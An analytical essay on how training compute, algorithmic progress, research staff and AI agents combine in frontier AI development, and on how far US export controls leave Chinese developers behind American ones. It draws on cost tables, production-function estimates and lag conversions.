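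Looking only at training compute can also overstate how much compute a reasoning model saves. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model writes many more tokens before it answers, so some of the compute saved in training is used at inference instead.

### Frontier models below 1e26 FLOP

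The strongest recent evidence that better algorithms can replace larger training runs comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 1e26 FLOP, and some used considerably less. He attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than simply to more compute.

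Grok 3 had passed 1e26 FLOP by February 2025, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4.5 probably had too. So some of the best models of 2026 were far more capable than the largest models of early 2025 despite using less training compute.

This also helps to judge the estimates of yearly progress. If methods had improved twofold a year, a 1e26 FLOP training run made 18 months after GPT-4.5 would be equivalent to 2.8e26 FLOP with the old methods, which is within the plausible range for GPT-4.5's own training compute. If they had improved tenfold a year, it would be equivalent to about 3.2e27 FLOP. The large improvement in models since GPT-4.5 fits the higher rate better, though some of it comes from longer reasoning at inference.

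An investigation by METR provides similar evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. Compute may still have grown at its earlier pace and contributed to the improvement, so the finding is better evidence of why progress sped up than of what drove progress as a whole.

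McCandlish's statement covers most of the 2026 models but not all, and the largest may have used more than 1e26 FLOP. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that draft announcements described Claude Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models and very expensive to run. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in Mythos's capabilities. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. This is compatible with McCandlish's statement, because a model could be much bigger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still stay below 1e26 FLOP.

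Anthropic may also be unusual. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures. OpenAI, by contrast, credits both compute and research for its recent gains in pretraining.

The disclosure has some credibility because it supports a rule that would bring more of Anthropic's own Claude models under regulation. McCandlish argued that a legal threshold of 1e26 FLOP misses capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 1e25 since June 2026.

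The disclosure is important but incomplete evidence about claim C, that no developer can reach the frontier without compute comparable to its rivals'. It shows that a developer can reach the frontier without the largest training run. But the total for a training run excludes the experiments used to develop its methods, so the disclosure does not show that a company with few chips could do the same. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI development.

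### Do better methods make extra compute worth less?

Better algorithms replace compute for a developer with a fixed target. If a new method reaches the target with a tenth of the compute, the developer no longer needs the other nine tenths to get there. Frontier developers are trying to make their models as capable as they can, so for them the answer depends on whether the method's gain changes with scale.

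Suppose again that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score. A method with a tenfold gain at every scale adds 10 points to every model, so going from 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP still adds 10 points. If the gain grows with compute, each tenfold increase adds more than 10 points. For the transformer compared with the LSTM, the gain grows 63% a year as compute grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold for each tenfold increase in compute.

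| Change in the gain with ten times the compute | Increase in effective compute | Points from ten times the compute | Points from 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 5 times | 7 | 0.29 |
| Stays the same | 10 times | 10 | 0.41 |
| Grows 2.2-fold | 22 times | 13.5 | 0.56 |

The first row describes methods that mainly help small models. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets, but not filtering worked best with enough compute. RL may belong in the last row, because it works only on a model that already solves some of its tasks. Forethought considers the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive.

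The answer also depends on whether the reduction in loss is measured in absolute or proportional terms. If a new method makes compute ten times as effective at every scale, the next FLOP lowers the pretraining loss by about a third less than it would have under the old method, because less reducible loss remains. The reduction is the same as before as a proportion of the remaining reducible loss.

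The two largest improvements in pretraining that Gundlach and colleagues identified became more valuable as compute grew. So better methods probably raised the value of extra compute for developers that had enough of it, although the evidence comes from very small models. We don't know whether this is also true of the methods behind the 2026 Claude models. Those models show how much a developer can gain without larger training runs than those of 2025. To find out what larger runs would have added, Anthropic would have to train with the same methods at several scales and publish the results.

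## How do chips and researchers together produce a better model?

Chips only do arithmetic. A company's staff have to keep them in use, divide them among competing uses and find methods worth running on them, so the gain from extra chips depends partly on the staff.

### From chips to training compute

Four numbers determine the compute of a training run:

training compute = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × time in seconds

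Nvidia's H100, the chip that most estimates use as a unit, has a top speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% of their top speed:

100,000 × 1e15 × 0.4 × 7.8e6 ≈ 3.1e26 FLOP

That is about eight times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The run takes 216 million chip-hours. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which would put the cost between about $320 million and $650 million.

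The 40% utilization depends heavily on engineers, who reduce the time chips sit idle waiting for data, for each other or for someone to restart a failed job. Raising it to 44% adds as much compute as 10,000 more chips, which would cost about $43 million to rent for the run at $2 per chip per hour. At 20%, the same cluster delivers only 1.6e26 FLOP. Two companies with identical clusters can therefore differ twofold in training compute, even if their training methods are equally good.

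### Where the compute goes

Developers use only a small part of their compute for the final training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024 and $5 billion on compute for research and development. Final runs, including GPT-4.5's, took about $500 million of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, generating data, other research and models that OpenAI never released, but no public figures separate these uses.

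The estimate relies on investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. The $1 billion in the documents for research compute is one year's share of a larger expense, and Epoch guessed that OpenAI was spreading $2 billion over two years. But Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their R&D spending when they went public.

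Newer figures show how AI companies divide their compute between R&D and serving users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates Anthropic's split for the first half of 2026 from the company's filing for a stock market listing.

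| Developer and period | Serving users | R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.0 billion, plus up to $0.1 billion for free users | At least $1.2 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | At least $5.9 billion | Unknown |
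| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | Not estimated | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | Not estimated | $216 million | 12.3% |

Anthropic's R&D figure includes its employees' own use of Claude. The table also shows spending, not FLOP. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

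A company can move chips between uses quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that when new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model in August, the chips allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. RL on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

### What would 10% more chips buy?

The answer depends on where the chips go. The table assumes that the developer adds 10% to a single use and changes nothing else.

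| Use | What 10% more compute adds | What the developer also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | About 10% more answers, or longer reasoning in each | Customers who will pay for them |
| Experiments | About 4% more research input | Ideas worth testing |
| Generating data | About 10% more examples | Suitable tasks and reliable graders |
| Final pretraining run | A cut of about 1.7% in the reducible loss | Fresh text and settings that work at the new scale |
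| Final RL run | About 4% of the run's total gain at its midpoint, 0.4% after three more doublings | Tasks that the model sometimes solves |

The figures for final runs come from the refitted Chinchilla formula and Khatri's RL experiments. The figure for experiments comes from a rule of thumb by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa (2026) uses in a note for METR. It says that research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, with exponents based on judgement rather than measurement. With the same staff, 10% more compute makes research about 4% faster (1.1^0.45 ≈ 1.04).

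Serving users pays for the next model, though it does not improve the current one. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, so each dollar spent on serving them brought in almost $7. Anthropic says that demand exceeded its available compute. At the same ratio of revenue to spending, 10% more serving capacity would have brought in another $1.6 billion. That ratio is an average, however, and the customers Anthropic could not serve might have paid less.

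A company could instead put all of its new chips into one use, such as final training runs. OpenAI's compute cost about $6.8 billion in 2024, so 10% more would have cost $680 million, more than it spent on all its final runs. That money could have made the final runs about 2.4 times as large. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, this would have cut each model's reducible loss by about 14%, if OpenAI had enough text.

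OpenAI could also have found the compute for this without buying more chips, by giving up about a seventh of its other R&D compute. It evidently thought the experiments were worth more. That may well have been right, because a new method can improve every later model, while a larger run improves only one. A company may also limit the size of a run because a larger model costs more to serve. A shortage of chips therefore did not by itself determine the size of OpenAI's final runs.

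### Complements and substitutes

The value of extra compute for experiments depends on how well compute and labour can replace each other. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like left and right shoes.

In AI research, it is plausible both that researchers' labour can replace compute and that it depends on compute. A careful researcher can use less compute by designing a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one, or by dropping a bad idea before testing it. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, and nobody can find out which without a large run.

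Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that gives the output from each combination of inputs. A common one has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- F is the effective amount of research.
- K is research compute and L is labour.
- γ sets how much weight compute has relative to labour.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. At 0, output depends entirely on the scarcer input.

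When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has the same form as Greenblatt's rule. The next table uses Greenblatt's weight for compute, 0.45, and starts with both inputs at 1.

| σ | 10% more compute | Ten times the compute | Ten times the labour | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +3.4% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | +4.3% | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
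| 1 | +4.4% | 2.8 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | +4.5% | 4.2 times | 5.1 times | 10 times |

The dispute about σ hardly matters for a small addition of compute, such as 10% more chips, unless σ is very close to zero. It matters a great deal when one input grows much faster than the other, as it would if AI multiplied a developer's research labour by ten. If σ is 0.5 and compute stays the same, even unlimited labour would multiply research by only 2.2.

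### What four companies' choices reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research it wants to do. The mix then follows the prices:

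ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

Here w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using much more than 10% more compute per employee, the two inputs are substitutes.

The first version of the analysis used this equation and gave σ = 2.58. At that value, a 10% rise in the relative price of labour leads a company to use about 28% more compute per employee.

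In the second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the models. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by the compute of the company's frontier training runs. A company with ten times the compute whose frontier training runs are also ten times larger can therefore run no more of these experiments. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

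The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Compute became much cheaper, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as buyers do with a substitute. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because models grew so quickly, but companies still shifted their spending towards them, as buyers do when they cannot do without something.

The data cannot show which version is right, mainly because nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the second version, so the analysis cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second version's estimate could therefore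 be badly wrong. Its almost perfect fit to the data is weak evidence that it is right, because training compute appears on both sides of its equation.

Epoch's figures for 2024 imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, rather than a third as much. An error of this kind would change only the constant if it were the same every year, but it would distort both estimates if the ratio changed as the companies grew.

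The other data are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Companies may also have bought more compute because scaling had started to work, regardless of price, and the first version would wrongly count those purchases as a response to prices. If the first version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate of σ, but doing so changed the result from substitutes to complements.

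### How much compute did past inventions need?

Another approach is to estimate the compute used in the experiments behind methods that developers now use. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the papers that introduced them.

Many of the innovations needed very little computing power to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would do that much arithmetic in about one second. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible number of operations because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers could check the result without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a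 method for spreading a model's training over many chips, required hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. Limiting total compute to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 would have ruled out about half, as would limiting researchers to hardware as fast as eight H100s. Barnett concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

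The count is little help in judging the other half, or how valuable each innovation was. It also leaves out failed experiments, closed models, RL methods and most of the later tests of whether an idea still helped at a larger scale. The lack of those later tests matters most, because the transformer's advantage over older designs seems to have grown with compute. A team with eight chips could invent the transformer but could not have found out how much it would improve a frontier model.

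However, the researchers had no strong reason to save compute. Under a limit, they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones earlier, so the limits might have prevented fewer innovations than the count suggests.

The total compute used to develop an innovation has also risen, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that took more than a negligible amount. If that continues to 2028, the typical one will take about 1e24 FLOP, or seven hours on the example cluster. A frontier company could easily supply that much, but most university groups could not. Small teams can still have important ideas, but they increasingly need a large stock of chips to test them.

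### Large clusters and disappointing models

A company with a great many chips does not reliably produce a leading model. Meta is the best-known example. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, which many developers found disappointing, and it held back the largest, Behemoth.

Meta responded by changing its staff. In June 2025 it paid about $14 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and gathered its AI work in a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It also used very large pay packages to recruit researchers from its competitors. The new unit released a model, Muse Spark, in 2026.

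Meta's offers are evidence that a company with plenty of chips can be short of people who know how to use them. They also fit the idea that chips and researchers are complements, since a good researcher is worth more to a company with a larger cluster. Meanwhile, Meta kept buying chips. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the new unit was using the equivalent of 996,000 H100s and Anthropic about 1.19 million, with margins of error that overlap widely. Anthropic's models led or nearly led the field in 2026, so if the two companies had similar compute, something else explains much of the difference between their models.

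The evidence on xAI, now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI, is more mixed. Its Grok 3 briefly led in capability before Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it, apparently with much less compute. This suggests that xAI built a competitive model but used compute less efficiently.

SpaceXAI's reputation for enormous clusters is also partly misleading. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the company's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data center in November 2026. But a year earlier, SpaceXAI had the least total computing power of the five developers Epoch tracks, equivalent to 615,000 H100s. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million, spread over several sites.

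SpaceXAI now rents chips to a competitor. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to rent Nvidia chips into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of them. One explanation is that the chips earn more with Anthropic's researchers and customers than with SpaceXAI's own. SpaceX may also want steady income from an expensive building programme.

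Neither case can show how much talent is worth. Meta changed its leadership, staff and number of chips within a year, while the whole field was improving, so nobody can say what the old team would have achieved by 2026. Luck may also have played a part, because models from the same developer vary so much in efficiency that a better model will often follow a bad one without any reorganisation. People also look for management failures mainly after a disappointing release, so they overlook equally troubled teams that had a lucky training run. Separating the effects of talent and compute would require a developer that replaced its researchers while keeping its compute fixed, or the reverse, and no frontier company has done either.

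### When compute does the research

So far, labour has meant people. Companies now use AI agents for part of the research, which lets them buy some of that labour in the form of chips. Whitfill and Wu write this as:

L = H + A × K/c

Here H is the number of human researchers, K is the compute set aside for agents, c is the compute one agent initially needed to do a researcher's work, and A is how much more efficient agents have become since then. The formula assumes that an agent can fully replace a researcher.

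OpenAI's agents do not yet complete most long research tasks on their own, but they are improving quickly. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the second report under that title, estimated that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed as the agents got better, so the figures do not measure the agents' ability alone.

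Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian news site iXBT, adds that they succeeded in 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. A shortage of good environments is one limit on RL that chips cannot fix, and agents are still weak at fixing it.

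The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. The top tenth used at least $23,000 worth. These are the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are probably lower. Still, $2,400 would rent 50 H100 chips for a full day at $2 an hour each. iXBT reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work for each researcher every day, up from 0.5 earlier. An agent's day may be worth much less than a person's, because work that looks finished often contains mistakes that people have to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

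If agents supply part of the labour, extra chips become more valuable because they increase both inputs to research. Under Greenblatt's rule, 10% more chips add 4.4% to research when people do all the work. If agents do half of the work and the company also gives them 10% more compute, the gain is about 7%. If agents do all of it, the gain is 10%. A developer short of chips would then be short of labour too, and could no longer make up the difference by hiring.

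That calculation treats agents and people as interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes instead that research consists of many complementary tasks, so those only people can do hold back the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a shortage of compute for experiments or training could hold research back in the same way, however many agents a company runs.

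OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. If losing 30% of the compute slows research as much as losing 40% of the people, compute has an exponent of about 0.59 in a rule like Greenblatt's, and 10% more compute adds nearly 6% to research. That is somewhat more than Greenblatt estimates. The staff were guessing about a hypothetical trade, but they work with both inputs every day.

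In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa estimates that this made each researcher about 2.8 times as productive, assuming that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that other work did not speed up. By Greenblatt's rule, research as a whole would then go about 1.8 times as fast with the same compute. That is close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. But the agreement could be a coincidence, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also dispute the conclusion.

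Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express, METR found that users of the company's most capable internal model believed they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's rule, that should make research nearly four times as fast. With σ at 0.5, research would be only twice as fast, because compute would limit it. The gap between 12 and 1.9 could be a sign that compute and labour are complements, though METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks. Or the employees may overestimate their productivity. Kwa cites an earlier METR trial in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The model behind the figure of 12 is also too new to have affected most of the period that METR measured.

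Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas with an agent. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars for computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after weak tests, and they did not change course after finding the problems in their own reviews. Both attempts ended with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent, so a larger budget would not have helped.

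## How large a lead does more compute buy?

A lead is easier to judge in months than in benchmark points. One can convert a compute advantage into months by calculating how long rivals would take to increase their compute by the same factor.

### Converting compute into time

Suppose frontier training runs grow g-fold each year, and one developer trains with f times as much compute as its rivals. The rivals reach that amount after t years, where g^t = f, so:

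t = ln(f) / ln(g)

The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, having 10% more compute than rivals gives a lead of about 25 days, and having ten times as much gives a lead of about 20 months. But rivals' methods also improve while they catch up. If methods become three times as efficient each year, rivals' effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, and the leads shrink to about 14 days and 11 months. The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's overall guess that methods improve tenfold a year.

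| Compute advantage | Methods stay the same | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 25 days | 14 days | 9 days |
| Twice as much | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Ten times as much | 20 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| 100 times as much | 39 months | 22 months | 15 months |

These are the times rivals need to match the leader's current model, and by then the leader will usually have a better one. The calculation assumes that all developers share the same methods and that those methods help equally at every scale. It also assumes that the leader puts its extra compute into a larger training run, although developers use most of their compute for other things.

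The exact growth rate of compute matters less. Epoch AI recommends four- to fivefold a year for the period up to May 2024, and *Epoch AI*, its overview of its findings, gives about fivefold a year since 2020. If methods stay the same, ten times the compute gives a lead of 17 months at fivefold growth, compared with 20 months at fourfold.

A slowdown in compute growth would matter more. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lasted about 1.4 times longer each year, and expects them to reach nine months, the longest worthwhile length, by around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from 4.1-fold to about 2.9-fold, and a tenfold advantage would be worth 26 months. If training compute stopped growing, rivals could catch up only through better methods. With methods improving threefold a year, matching a tenfold advantage would take them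 25 months instead of 11.

The same compute advantage equals more months of lead when training runs grow slowly, but converting compute into months also becomes less reliable. If leading developers have stopped making their runs larger, they have presumably found better uses for their chips, and the size of a run is no longer a good guide to who is ahead. There are already signs of this. *Epoch AI* lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, while most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP.

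### How much less compute do Chinese developers have?

US restrictions on chip exports to China are the nearest thing to an experiment that gives similar developers different amounts of compute, since nobody has run one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has progressively tightened these restrictions since October 2022, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients.

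The size of the resulting gap depends on whether one counts spending or chips. Mint reports an estimate by the bank UBS that China's leading internet companies made about $57 billion in capital investments in 2025, much of it for AI, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. By Epoch's estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta's AI unit and SpaceXAI together had the equivalent of about 4.5 million at the end of 2025, not counting Google.

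The compute gap between individual US and Chinese companies is larger than the gap between the two countries, because many Chinese developers share the national supply. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

China's own chips have done little to close the gap so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. David Feith gave a lower estimate for 2026 in testimony on the website of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. He estimated that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

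Leading Chinese researchers have blamed a shortage of compute for Chinese companies' lag behind American ones. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who headed the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that American companies devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Chinese companies are "stretched thin" because serving customers takes up most of their resources.

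Lin's point about customers suggests that the gap in research compute is wider than the gap in total compute. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of an American rival's compute and uses 80% of it to serve customers, while the rival uses half of its own. The rival then has 25 times as much compute left for research.

At the same conference, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), said the gap with the United States might be widening. He sounded more hopeful in June. After Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times.

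### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The table includes later estimates, which do not all measure the same thing. Many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese.

| Period | Comparison | Lag |
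|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models and the US frontier | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Autumn 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Forecast | Chinese models and the US frontier | Up to 9 months |

The estimate for early 2026 is from Epoch AI. The last three are from the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which attributes them to Mozilla, Epoch and recent reports about tighter US restrictions. The lag seems to have grown during 2026, but six to seven months is close to the earlier average, and even nine months would be well within the earlier range.

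A lag in months also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found in early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its index. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch measured from September 2024, 8 points would take about seven months. The frontier may have moved faster in 2026, or the timing of a few releases may have made the lag look short.

Release dates alone can change the estimated lag considerably, scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, with an index score of about 139. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 137 in September 2024, and o1 had reached 143 in December. R1 was therefore about four months behind the nearest weaker frontier model but only one month behind the nearest stronger one. A straight line between the two OpenAI models puts the lag at about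 three months. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trends, which are less sensitive to single releases.

For a tenfold difference in compute, the conversion predicts a lag of 7 to 20 months, depending on how fast methods improve. The seven-month average is at the short end of that range. Chinese developers have also done better than an early forecast. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) projected that developers without access to better chips would fall two to three years behind the frontier. Its estimate of a tenfold cost penalty by 2027 assumed that export controls would work perfectly, which they did not.

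### DeepSeek's cheap models

People who doubt that compute is decisive usually cite DeepSeek, which released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 a few weeks later. Epoch estimates that V3 took 3.4e24 FLOP to train and R1 took 4.0e24, each about a tenth of the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The table compares R1 and a later model from Moonshot, another Chinese developer, with American models. Epoch calls its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

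| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0e24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 138.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3e25 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6e25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2e24 | 145.1 |

Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and only matched it, but its developer, xAI, used compute inefficiently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a fairer comparison. It used about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored 2 points higher.

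Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking is a stronger example, because the gap in compute was still large at the end of 2025. It came out three months after GPT-5 and scored 5 points lower, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year, so it was about seven months behind. Its training used about a sixteenth as much compute as GPT-5's. The conversion predicts a lag of 9 to 23 months for a gap that large.

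In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. That covered renting chips for the final run at $2 per chip per hour, but not earlier research, experiments on methods and data, staff, or the price of buying the chips. At the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs made up 12% to 23% of R&D compute spending. If DeepSeek's share was similar, the computing behind V3 cost about $25 million to $46 million. That is still far less than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, although OpenAI's figure covers a whole year and many models.

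DeepSeek is good evidence that a developer can come close to the frontier with much less training compute than its rivals, though it did not take the lead. Mint reports that Western researchers have adopted some of the techniques that DeepSeek published, so developers with more chips could benefit from them too.

The company has also had trouble without American chips. According to people who spoke to Mint, it tried chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers while developing its next flagship model in 2025, found the results unacceptable, and turned to Nvidia chips for some of the training.

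### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is the most serious complication. It lets a Chinese company benefit from compute that an American company paid for, so the Chinese company may lag less than it would using only its own chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot denies that distillation explains its Kimi K3 model's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

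It is unclear how much distillation contributes. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which found that distillation had become a mainstream industrial practice. According to the article, distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips. A developer can therefore appear closer to the frontier on a few skills than it is overall.

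Chinese developers also have more American chips than the export rules suggest. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. According to the Hindustan Times, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes about a fifth to smuggling and nearly a quarter to remote access.

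If smuggled chips do make up a third of the supply, China would have had two-thirds as much compute without them. By the conversion, its lag would have been two months longer if methods improve threefold, or three and a half months longer if they don't improve at all. In that case, the lag since 2023 arose under controls that were only partly effective, and stricter enforcement might have lengthened it.

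The gap between American and Chinese models can look small or large depending on the benchmark. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the best models from each country at 2.7% in April. By December, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Frontier models had improved in the meantime, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its tests in ways that put Chinese models slightly further behind.

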